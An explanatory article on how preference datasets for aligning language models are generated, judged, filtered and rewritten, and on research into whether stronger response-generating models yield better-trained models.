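# How the strength of the model that wrote the responses affects filtered and regenerated alignment data

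## Preference data and the models that produce it

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt and two responses to it, one that a judge preferred (the chosen response) and one that the judge ranked lower (the rejected response). Developers use these records to align large language models, which means adjusting a model that already writes fluent text to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful.

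In early datasets, people compared the responses, which often came from the model being trained or a close relative. Other language models now do much of the writing and comparing. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes typical preference data as pairs of responses from a diverse pool of models, ranked by another model. Automatic steps then sort, relabel or rewrite the responses, and one criticism is that these steps often ignore how capable the model that wrote each response was. A pool can include one model with 7 billion parameters (7B), the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and another with 70 billion. The larger model usually does better on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Researchers disagree about how much that difference matters to the model that learns from the data.

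### One prompt through the pipeline

A prompt might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. Four language models, called the generators, each write an answer. Three correctly give 16:15, with more or less explanation. The fourth treats 95 minutes as 0.95 of an hour and gives 15:37.

A judge then rates each answer. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), the published recipe for the Tülu 3 family of open models, uses a language model as the judge. The judge gives each answer one to five points for each of four qualities: helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. An answer with marks of 5, 5, 4 and 5 averages 4.75. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen response, and one of the lower-rated answers, picked at random, becomes the rejected response. The rejected response may be the wrong answer, 15:37, or it may be a correct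 answer with a thinner explanation, in which case the pair gives a much weaker training signal.

The pair then goes through a filter, which can keep, change or remove it. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that drop some pairs, or flip their labels, based on scores from one or more reward models (models that score each response to predict which one people would prefer).

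A developer can also replace a response instead of discarding it. Lambert and colleagues had their own pool of models write new responses to prompts from several existing datasets. For almost 20,000 other pairs, they deliberately produced a worse response. OpenAI's GPT-4o loosened one constraint in the prompt, and the answer to the loosened prompt, which breaks the original instructions, became the rejected response. Replacing a response can change which model wrote it while the prompt stays the same, but the model doesn't have to change. When the developers of the Olmo 3 models found reasoning traces that broke off unfinished, they regenerated them with QwQ-32B, the model that had written the originals (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

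The trained model is the one that learns from the finished pair. Generator, judge and trained model are roles, and one model can fill more than one of them. For the Tülu 3 data, GPT-4o both wrote responses and scored them, so it sometimes scored its own. The Tülu model being trained also wrote some of the responses.

### Who wrote the responses in four datasets

Four public datasets show how much the set of models that write the responses can vary. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, HH-RLHF, which was built at the AI company Anthropic. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a safety dataset. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that the Tülu 3 developers later adapted.

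| Dataset | Generators | Judge | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Mainly 52B models from one developer | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons |
| BeaverTails | One 7B model, Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers | 361,903 comparisons on each of two criteria |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 255,864 responses |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 22 outside models, plus the Tülu model itself | GPT-4o | 271,409 pairs for the 8B model, 334,302 for the 70B |

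The responses in HH-RLHF came from a series of 52B models, although Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, class its harmlessness portion as the work of a single generator. Bai and colleagues began with a 52B model that behaved as if its prompt were full of good example dialogues. Later they had that model write several responses, most often 16, and used a 52B preference model to select among them before a crowdworker saw any. In the last phase they deployed a succession of 52B models trained on the earlier comparisons, with updates roughly every week. The parameter count stayed the same while the training changed, which is one reason to treat size as only a rough proxy for strength.

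Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails by prompting Alpaca-7B with questions that other researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers. They sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, to get several different responses from the one model. Crowdworkers ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues then used the resulting data to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, the same model that had written the responses.

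For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from UltraFeedback's pool of 17, which ranges from Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B to GPT-4. They included several sizes from the same family, such as the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA2, because models in a family tend to write alike and the different sizes would give responses of similar style but varying quality. If every response in a certain style were also good, a trained model could learn the style instead of the quality. GPT-4 scored all four responses to a prompt together, including its own when it was one of the four models.

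The Tülu 3 pool has a similar range, from InternLM2.5 1.8B to Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o. One component of the mix has 19,444 pairs, each containing a response from the Tülu model and one from an outside model. A response is called on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if any other model did.

Other developers use no judge and label each response as chosen or rejected according to which model wrote it. In orca_dpo_pairs, an Intel dataset described by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13B LLaMA model wrote every rejected one. The Olmo 3 developers did much the same for their reasoning models, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. They explain that a judge needs a diverse pool to choose from, and that few open models write out their reasoning. They then filtered unsuitable topics and mentions of other models'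 identities out of the chosen responses only, on the theory that a faulty rejected response may provide a useful contrast.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used the same shortcut with much smaller models, for example preferring a 3B model's responses to a 1.5B model's. They did this partly to save money, since they estimated that GPT-4o's ratings in the Tülu 3 recipe cost about $10,000.

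### Learning from one response, and from two

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. The model sees a prompt and a response, and its weights shift so that the response becomes more probable. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the loss, which is the number that training pushes down:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

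Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the whole response. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset. SFT needs only one response per prompt, so with preference data it uses the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both, and developers usually apply it after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older method first trains a reward model on the comparisons. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. DPO folds the two stages into one loss. Its building block is a ratio of two probabilities for the same response:

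$$R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is again the trained model. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the trained model as it stood before DPO began. The ratio therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. The loss compares the ratio for the chosen response, $y_w$ (for "winner"), with the ratio for the rejected one, $y_l$ (for "loser"):

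$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log R(y_w) - \beta \log R(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The logarithms are natural. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.

We can apply the formula to the train question, with 16:15 as the chosen answer and 15:37 as the rejected one. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms equal 0. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 6, the difference between the two log-ratios becomes 10. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives 1, so the loss falls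 to $-\log \sigma(1)$, or about 0.313.

The loss depends only on this margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12, the loss would still be 0.313, even though the model would be less likely than before to write the correct answer in those exact words. The SFT loss, by contrast, rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely.

A pair also affects training less as its margin grows. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters, weights each pair by $\sigma$ of minus the scaled margin. This pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.27 by the time the loss reaches 0.313.

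Lambert and colleagues, who developed Tülu 3, and Curci and colleagues use a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, which is meant to reduce the advantage of long responses. The division also changes the scale of $\beta$, which Lambert and colleagues set to 5, so $\beta$ values with and without the division are not comparable.

Neither loss has a term for which model wrote a response, so the generator's strength can affect the trained model only through the text of the responses.

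### Three meanings of generator strength

The claim examined here is that automatic filters and rewriters often treat responses with the same score as interchangeable, even when one came from a far more capable model, and that this can harm training. In the Tülu 3 recipe, correct answers from GPT-4o and the 1.8B InternLM2.5 would count equally if both had an average score of 4.75.

It is reasonable to ignore which model wrote a response if the score captures everything in the text that matters, because the trained model sees only the text. The generator's strength can therefore matter only if it leaves something in the text that the score misses. This might be an error that the judge overlooked, a habit of style, or a phrasing that the trained model would hardly ever produce itself. These different mechanisms suggest different definitions of a "strong" generator.

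The simplest measure is absolute strength, meaning how well the generator itself does on benchmarks. In one pairing that Geng and colleagues tested, the 3B Llama model that wrote the chosen responses scored 75.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

The generator gap is the score of the model that wrote the chosen response minus the score of the model that wrote the rejected one. The 1B Llama model that wrote the rejected responses scored 44.4%, which is 31.3 percentage points below the 3B model. The quality gap is the difference between the two responses in a single pair, and it can have the opposite sign from the generator gap. On a given problem, the 1B model may be right and the 3B model wrong, and a recipe that labels by model size will then teach the wrong preference. Where a judge assigns the labels, the chosen response may come from the weaker generator, which makes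 the generator gap negative for that pair.

The third idea is closeness to the trained model. The trained model in this example, an 8B Tülu model after SFT, scored 76.0%, almost level with the 3B generator. Similar scores do not guarantee similar text, since two models can solve the same problems in different words. A more direct measure is the probability that the trained model assigns to the generator's response. On-policy responses are the natural extreme on this measure, and DPO was close to it at first because Rafailov and colleagues assume pairs that come from the model about to be trained. For data from elsewhere, when the original model is not available, they first fit the reference model to the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between that model and the data.

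In practice, the three quantities tend to change together. Replacing the 3B Llama model with GPT-4o means that a stronger model writes the chosen responses, which also widens the gap to the 1B model. The chosen responses also come from outside the Llama family, on which the Tülu model was built, so they are probably further from what the trained model would write. If the trained model then gets better or worse, we can't tell from this swap alone which of the three changes was responsible.

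Separating the effects of the quality gap, the chosen responses' absolute quality, and the responses' closeness to the trained model's own output takes more careful experiments. Varying only the rejected responses changes the gap while the chosen responses stay the same. Raising the quality of both sides by the same amount changes absolute quality without changing the gap. Testing closeness requires comparing the trained model's own responses with equally good responses from another model.

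## What automatic filters and rewriters take into account

Most automatic filters use the text of the responses and do not take into account which model wrote them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods for cleaning preference data. These methods generally use a language-model judge, a reward model or a simple rule to find pairs with unreliable labels, then drop the pairs or flip their labels.

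Other operations decide which responses to pair in the first place, or change the text itself. The main ones differ in what they use:

| Operation | What it uses | Does it use the generator's identity or strength? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or flipping pairs by score | The prompt and both responses | No |
| Requiring a minimum score gap or confidence | The difference between the two scores | No |
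| Pairing the best and worst of n responses | The scores of all n responses | No |
| Rewriting for format | The prompt, the original response, layout instructions and sometimes search results | No |
| Replacing a response with a stronger model's answer | The prompt and the developer's choice of model | Yes, for the new response |
| Labelling pairs by model size | The sizes of the two generators | Yes |
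| Excluding generators by leaderboard rating | Each generator's rating | Yes |

### Scores and score gaps

The simplest way to use a score is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this for SFT in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. They then trained models on the highest-scoring responses, the lowest-scoring ones, or ordinary samples. They compared the trained models by average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT model compares a model's answers with reference answers.

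A 4B Llama model averaged 13.9% after training on the best responses, 13.8% on ordinary samples and 12.0% on the worst. The figures for a 3B Qwen model were 17.4%, 16.8% and 15.1%. In both cases, avoiding the worst response mattered more than finding the best. Gemma wrote all the responses, so the whole effect came from differences among one model's responses.

For preference data, a developer can keep both the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each prompt from the SFT version of the model they were about to train. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them, and the developers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply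 learn to prefer a certain length.

For safety prompts, the recipe also required the best response to score above 3 and to beat the worst by at least one point. A pair scoring 3 and 1 would fail despite its two-point gap. The recipe has no rule about generator strength, but it has little need for one because all four responses come from the model being trained, so the generator's strength is the same throughout.

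Some filters express the gap between two scores as a confidence, usually with the same $\sigma$ function that appears in the DPO loss:

$$c = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $y_1$ is the response with the higher score. Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5, and a gap of about 1.39 gives 0.8. For a single reward model, setting a confidence threshold is therefore equivalent to setting a minimum score gap.

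A wide score gap isn't always a reason to keep a pair. Yeh and colleagues describe a filter that removes whole prompts based on the gap and the rejected response's score, on the theory that bad prompts tend to produce low-quality responses that vary a lot. In a mixed pool of generators, however, a wide gap may only mean that a 70B model and a 7B model answered the same prompt. The scores alone don't show whether the prompt was confusing or the generators were mismatched, so a record of which model wrote each response could improve a filter.

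### Rewriting and replacement

A rewriter changes a response but is meant to keep its content. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) introduced ReAlign, a method that mainly changes a response's layout. Its developers defined 46 types of task, such as writing an email or solving a maths puzzle, and wrote a description of a good format for each. A classifier assigns each prompt to one of these types. For five types that depend heavily on facts, the system also runs a Google search and collects relevant snippets.

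A language model such as ChatGPT then receives the prompt, the original response, the format description and any search results. It checks whether the format suits the request before writing a new version. For a maths puzzle, the format consists of a short analysis, numbered steps, an explanation and a clearly marked result. The developers exempt tasks such as poetry and story writing altogether.

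The system uses several rules to catch failed rewrites. It keeps the original if the rewrite is less than half as long, or if only one of the two versions of a coding answer contains code. For exam problems, it rejects a rewrite that lacks the correct result.

None of these inputs identifies the original author. The developers applied ReAlign to No Robots, a dataset written by skilled human writers, and to Alpaca, whose responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The rewriting model received the same kinds of information in both cases.

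ReAlign's largest reported gains were in mathematics. LLaMA-2-13B scored 46.8% on GSM8K after SFT on the benchmark's original training solutions and 56.6% after SFT on the rewritten ones. Mistral-7B rose from 57.6% to 62.5%. Gains on general conversation were smaller. On a combined score out of 10, LLaMA-2-13B went from 5.17 to 5.44 with the Alpaca data and from 6.18 to 6.24 with the Open-Platypus data.

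It is unclear how much of the improvement in mathematics came from layout. The rewriter also lengthened the GSM8K solutions, from an average of 131 tokens to 328. The developers tested longer, more detailed explanations separately and concluded that a well-organized format mattered more, but a capable rewriter may also make the reasoning clearer as it reorganizes a solution. The developers acknowledge that the method depends on the rewriter's ability and worked less well with open models of the time, such as LLaMA 2. Because the rewriter contributes to the text, a dataset that lists only the original author gives an incomplete account of where the text came from.

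Some developers replace a response entirely, discarding the old one and asking another model for a new one. They usually choose that model mainly for its strength. Xu and colleagues describe the common approach as taking responses from whichever models do best on benchmarks. Meta, for instance, trained its 3B Llama 3.2 model on responses from the 405B Llama 3.1, the largest in that family. This approach assumes that stronger models provide better training responses. Xu and colleagues dispute that assumption because they found that larger models were often worse sources of training responses than mid-sized ones, a pattern they call the Larger Models' Paradox.

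### Do filters neglect generator strength?

Two papers come close to claiming that filters ignore the generator's strength, but each makes a different criticism. In the first, Xu and colleagues examined common measures for selecting training data, including response quality, difficulty and length. They object that these measures ignore compatibility, meaning how well a generator's responses suit the particular model that will learn from them. This criticism would still apply to a filter that recorded every generator's benchmark score, because the score doesn't measure compatibility.

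*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some correct preference pairs are too difficult for a model of limited capacity and make it worse. It criticizes developers for trying to remove errors from preference data on the assumption that any correct pair will help any model. This criticism concerns the pair's difficulty and the trained model's capacity, so it would apply even if one generator had written the whole dataset.

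Some researchers do use generator strength. In recipes that label pairs by model size, it is the only basis for the preference. Geng and colleagues also used it to filter UltraFeedback, removing every response from a model whose rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, was near or above that of the 3B Llama 3.2 model. They wanted every remaining response to come from a weaker model than the ones they planned to train. Such a filter is easy to build when a dataset records which model wrote each response.

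The claim that filters neglect the generator's strength is therefore accurate for filters that rely on scores, but too broad for the field as a whole. Even for score-based filters, the omission may not matter. If stronger models usually write better responses, and the judge can tell which responses are better, then selecting high-scoring responses will also favor stronger models.

Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen2.5 3B with responses from Qwen2.5 1.5B and always labeled the 3B model's response as the chosen one. They then asked GPT-4o to label the same pairs using the Tülu 3 judging method, without any information about which model wrote each response. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

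An agreement rate of 80.5% corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the 3B model. Suppose the judge instead chooses from a pool of one response from that model and three from the 1.5B model, and the same odds apply to each comparison between the two models. As a rough estimate, under a standard model of choice, the judge would pick the 3B response about 58% of the time, compared with 25% if it chose at random. It would pick one of the 1.5B responses the other 42% of the time.

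Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B Tülu model on each set of labels. Across 11 benchmarks, it averaged 63.4 with the size labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, but the gaps were larger on some individual benchmarks. The model scored higher with the size labels on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1 to 29.9) and higher with GPT-4o's labels on TruthfulQA (62.4 to 57.7), which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

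This experiment changed only the labels on identical text from the same two generators. It shows that a judge's scores carry much of the information in a generator's size. It can't show whether stronger generators would have produced a better model, or whether a judge would add anything in a more varied pool. Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two models, labelled by size, consistently gave worse results than responses from many models ranked by a judge. They attribute much of the difference to the narrow range of generators.

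Indirect selection also requires responses from more than one model. If every response to a prompt comes from the same model, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, filtering by score can pick out that model's better responses but can't add responses from a stronger one.

### What selection cannot repair

A filter can only choose among responses that already exist. Yeh and colleagues showed how often this could be a problem in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They drew 80 random pairs from its helpfulness portion and 80 from its harmlessness portion. Three members of their lab then relabelled the pairs, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad."

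By majority vote, the annotators preferred the originally rejected response in about 25% of pairs and judged both responses bad in another 25%. These percentages are rough because the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is also small, and all three annotators came from the same group.

Among the pairs with two bad responses, Yeh and colleagues traced 39% to harmful suggestions in both responses, 36% to misinformation or irrelevant answers in both, and the remaining 25% to differences in what people value in a response. In one pair, the user asks about the best time to rob a neighbour's house, and both responses offer practical advice. The original crowdworker still had to prefer one.

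Flipping the label on a pair like that makes the other burglary tip the preferred answer. A score floor like the one in LLM-jp-4 would remove the pair, and with it anything the model might have learned about handling such a request. Only a new response, from a person or a model able to refuse properly, gives the dataset a good answer to that prompt. Two poor responses can still be useful for DPO when one is clearly better, but that is often not the case in pairs like this.

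Disagreements between annotators had other causes. Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of them to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions such as travel recommendations, and 2% to labelling mistakes. A stronger generator wouldn't resolve differences in taste, such as whether a traveller would rather visit Legoland or go shopping.

Label flipping has also failed on pairs that a model finds hard to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues ranked pairs by how poorly a model predicted their labels after training on other pairs. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, in case those labels were wrong, and trained a model on the pairs in order from easiest to hardest. Its win rate on separate test prompts still dropped once it reached the hard pairs, which suggests that mislabelling was not the main reason those pairs hurt performance.

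### When confidence filtering works

Whether a filter can remove wrong labels depends on which response pairs have them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by deliberately adding errors. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that is small by current standards, to summarize Reddit posts and hold conversations. The model itself wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers randomly grouped into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences.

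The researchers then corrupted those preferences in three ways. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise made mistakes more likely when the two responses had similar scores. Gaussian noise added a random error to each score before the comparison, which also caused more mistakes on close pairs.

Under one setting of stochastic noise, a pair whose scores differ by 0.5 gets the wrong label about 38% of the time, while a pair whose scores differ by 3 gets it about 5% of the time. Removing close pairs therefore removes a disproportionate share of the errors. If instead every label has the same 20% chance of being wrong, 20% of the remaining labels will still be wrong, however many close pairs the filter removes.

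The training results followed this pattern. A confidence threshold of 0.8 consistently improved the models under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with random noise. A threshold of 0.99 hurt in every condition because it left too little data. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, generally didn't help and sometimes hurt.

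In these experiments, the filter calculated confidence with the same reward model that defined the correct answers and scored the results. This gave it a perfect judge, which developers don't have in practice. More recent work has tested confidence with weaker judges. The experiments also used the same generator throughout, so they are evidence about filtering labels but not about mixing strong and weak generators.

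### Weak judges and weak generators

A weak model can produce good labels for text that it could not have written. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, kept the existing responses in HH-RLHF and changed only the source of the labels. They used "teacher" to mean a model that labels pairs, although many other papers use it for a model that writes responses.

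Tao and Li first trained OPT-125M on part of the dataset with its human labels. That model chose between the two responses in each remaining pair, and they trained larger models on its choices. A separate reward model scored the models from 1.3B to 13B parameters about as high as models trained on the human labels, or slightly higher.

They also varied the judge while training the same 1.3B model. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave nearly the same results, and OPT-125M sometimes did better than GPT-4. The smaller judges had trained on human labels from this dataset, while GPT-4 had only a written prompt, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a judge's general ability poorly predicts how useful its labels will be on a particular dataset.

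OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but it mostly disagreed where the choice mattered least. When it agreed with the labels, the reward model scored the chosen response an average of 2.27 points above the rejected one. When it disagreed, its choice scored an average of 0.36 points below the alternative, and in 44.3% of these cases its choice scored higher. GPT-4 was also less consistent on the pairs where OPT-125M disagreed with the labels. Over ten repeated judgements, its most common answer received 66% of its votes on these pairs, compared with 84% on the others.

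Tao and Li also trained a model only on the pairs where the weak judge contradicted the human labels. Its reward score still rose by 1.79 points over the untuned model, compared with 2.61 points when training on all the pairs. Part of both gains may have come from imitation, because their procedure includes SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. When both responses in a pair are acceptable, imitating either one can improve an untuned model.

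These errors on close pairs are the kind that confidence filtering should be able to reduce. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this with small judges. They gave each pair a weight between 0 and 1:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

The symbols $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.76. The method multiplies each pair's training loss by this weight, so uncertain pairs stay in the dataset but have little influence.

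In one test on HH-RLHF, a 0.5B Qwen model labelled pairs for a 7B one. With confidence weighting, a separate reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than an SFT model's on 75.2% of prompts. The figure was 72.0% with Tao and Li's method, 71.3% when Afzali and colleagues kept only the most confident 30% of pairs, and 71.1% with human labels. These are single runs, so small differences could be due to chance. The advantage of confidence weighting tended to shrink for larger models, and with a 14B Qwen model Tao and Li's method scored slightly higher, at 81.4% compared with 80.6%.

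The newer judges also matched human labels more often. Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M to output a score directly, and it matched 63.8% of the human labels on HH-RLHF. Their version of Tao and Li's method matched only 52.1%, barely better than guessing. But these labels are an uncertain measure of accuracy, since Yeh and colleagues' annotators reversed about a quarter of those they checked.

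All of these comparisons used responses from the same existing dataset, so the success of a 125M judge is not evidence that a 125M generator would have worked as well. It does suggest that indirect selection can work with a fairly weak judge. If the pattern of errors carries over to pools that mix responses from different models, a small judge should usually pick a 70B model's answer over a 1.8B model's, but would be less reliable at choosing between answers from two strong generators.

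## Generator strength when responses are imitated

Xu and colleagues argued against always using the strongest generator, based on a large SFT experiment from late 2024. Some later studies support their conclusion, and others contradict it.

### Twenty generators and five small models

The researchers gave the same 100,000 instructions to 19 open models with 1.5B to 405B parameters. They then trained five base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions, on each generator's answers. The base models had 1.5B to 4B parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. A twentieth generator, GPT-4, was used only in a separate comparison.

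The main score is the average of two win rates, one from Arena-Hard and one from AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length on AlpacaEval 2 only. The reference answers on both benchmarks come from versions of GPT-4, so small models score low. These are the averages for seven of the generators, calculated from the published win rates:

| Generator | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 4B |
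|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

The Gemma and Llama results show the Larger Models' Paradox. Gemma 9B was a better generator than Gemma 27B for four of the five base models, and Llama 70B was better than Llama 405B for four of the five.

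The Gemma result is more reliable than the Llama result. To measure chance variation, Xu and colleagues trained the 4B model on four random samples of 80,000 instructions, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.375 points. The samples came from the same 100,000 instructions and overlapped heavily, so entirely new instructions would probably produce more variation. For the two 3B models and the 4B model, the 9B Gemma generator led by 1.4 to 1.7 points, which is hard to explain by chance. The 70B Llama generator led the 405B one by only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

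A follow-up with an 8B Llama base model reversed the strength of the two cases. The 70B generator now beat the 405B one by a clearer margin, 17.9 to 16.3, while the 27B Gemma model edged past the 9B one, 25.0 to 24.0. (These averages also include AlpacaEval 2's uncorrected win rate.)

The paradox applies within model families, where a larger generator often did no better than a medium-sized one and sometimes did worse. Small generators were not better in general. Qwen2.5 72B was among the best generators for every base model, and the 4B model averaged only 1.5 when trained on answers from the old Qwen2 1.5B.

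Generators from the base model's own family had an advantage for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but not for Llama. The best generator for the 2B Gemma base model was the 2B Gemma chat model, which Google built from that base. The 3B Qwen2.5 model also learned more from its own chat version than from any other generator, including the 72B. This has little practical use, since anyone who has the chat version already has the model they want. No Llama generator took the 3B Llama base model above 5.5, about half of what it reached with the 9B Gemma generator.

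Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by suggesting that a large model's answers may be too hard for a small model to learn from, just as a good college textbook may be too hard for a primary school pupil. They built a score that combines answer quality with how well the answers suit the base model.

### Filtering compared with changing the generator

In a rough comparison across the same experiments, the choice of generator affected scores more than filtering did. Best-of-five sampling from Gemma 2 9B raised the 4B model's average only from 13.76 to 13.92. In a separate experiment with seven generators, the average was 5.72 with GPT-4 and 16.15 with Qwen2.5 72B.

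Those two experiments used different instructions. The filtering test drew on synthetic instructions, while the other used a mixture of human-written and synthetic ones. But the filtering test used the same instructions as the main experiment with 19 generators, so a fairer comparison is possible:

| Average score of the 4B model | Choosing among five answers from Gemma 2 9B | Choosing among 19 generators |
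|---|---|---|
| Worst choice to best | 12.0 to 13.9 | 1.5 to 15.0 |
| Typical choice to best | 13.8 to 13.9 | 8.1 to 15.0 |

The choice of generator mattered far more on both measures. Weak generators that no developer would pick today partly inflate the range, but even Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B span almost three points.

The filter in this test was also not very good. Xu and colleagues had three reward models rate every generator's answers, and checked how well each one's average ratings predicted which generators' answers would train the best models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The reward model that chose among the five answers had an average correlation of 0.57, the lowest of the three. The best, a 27B model, reached 0.87. Also taking the base model into account raised the best correlation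 only to 0.89.

That high correlation weakens the argument that score-based filters miss what matters about a generator. A good reward model could have identified most of the better generators by scoring answers from all 19, without information about which model wrote each answer. It still would not have revealed the paradox, because the ratings rose with model size in every family except Phi-3.

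The benchmarks may also have affected the results, because automatic judges tend to favour long answers. Xu and colleagues suspect this is why GPT-4, whose answers were shorter than those of the open models, came last of the seven generators. Length can't easily explain the whole gap, because on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2 the model trained on GPT-4's answers won 6.6% of comparisons, while the next lowest won 9.5%. Across the 19 open generators, answer length had a correlation of 0.59 with the trained models' ranking, well below the correlation for the best reward model.

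### Gains that rise with generator strength

In 2025, Geng and colleagues found a much more regular pattern. They further fine-tuned the 8B Tülu SFT model on answers from one of six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1.5B to 72B, and measured the average change across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and other skills.

Each step up in generator strength, up to 72B, gave a better result, but fine-tuning improved the Tülu model only when the generator was stronger than the Tülu model itself. The Tülu model averaged 57.2 before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 3B was about level with it at 57.5, and Qwen2.5 1.5B was far below at 45.8.

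Copying the same weak responses can hurt a stronger model more, because its own answers are better to begin with. In another experiment, they fine-tuned two Llama chat models on the chosen responses from their filtered version of UltraFeedback, all written by models weaker than either Llama model. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0, while the 8B model's fell from 63.9 to 56.1.

The 3B Llama model almost matched the Tülu model on GSM8K, but training the Tülu model on the Llama model's answers lowered its score from 76.0% to 70.3%. Imitating an equally good model may still disrupt what the trained model already does well.

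A toy experiment illustrates how imitation moves a model towards its examples, though it can overshoot them. Before SFT, a 3B Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. The average fell to 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings, and to 2.9 after SFT on answers with two. SFT on answers with nine headings raised it to 24.6.

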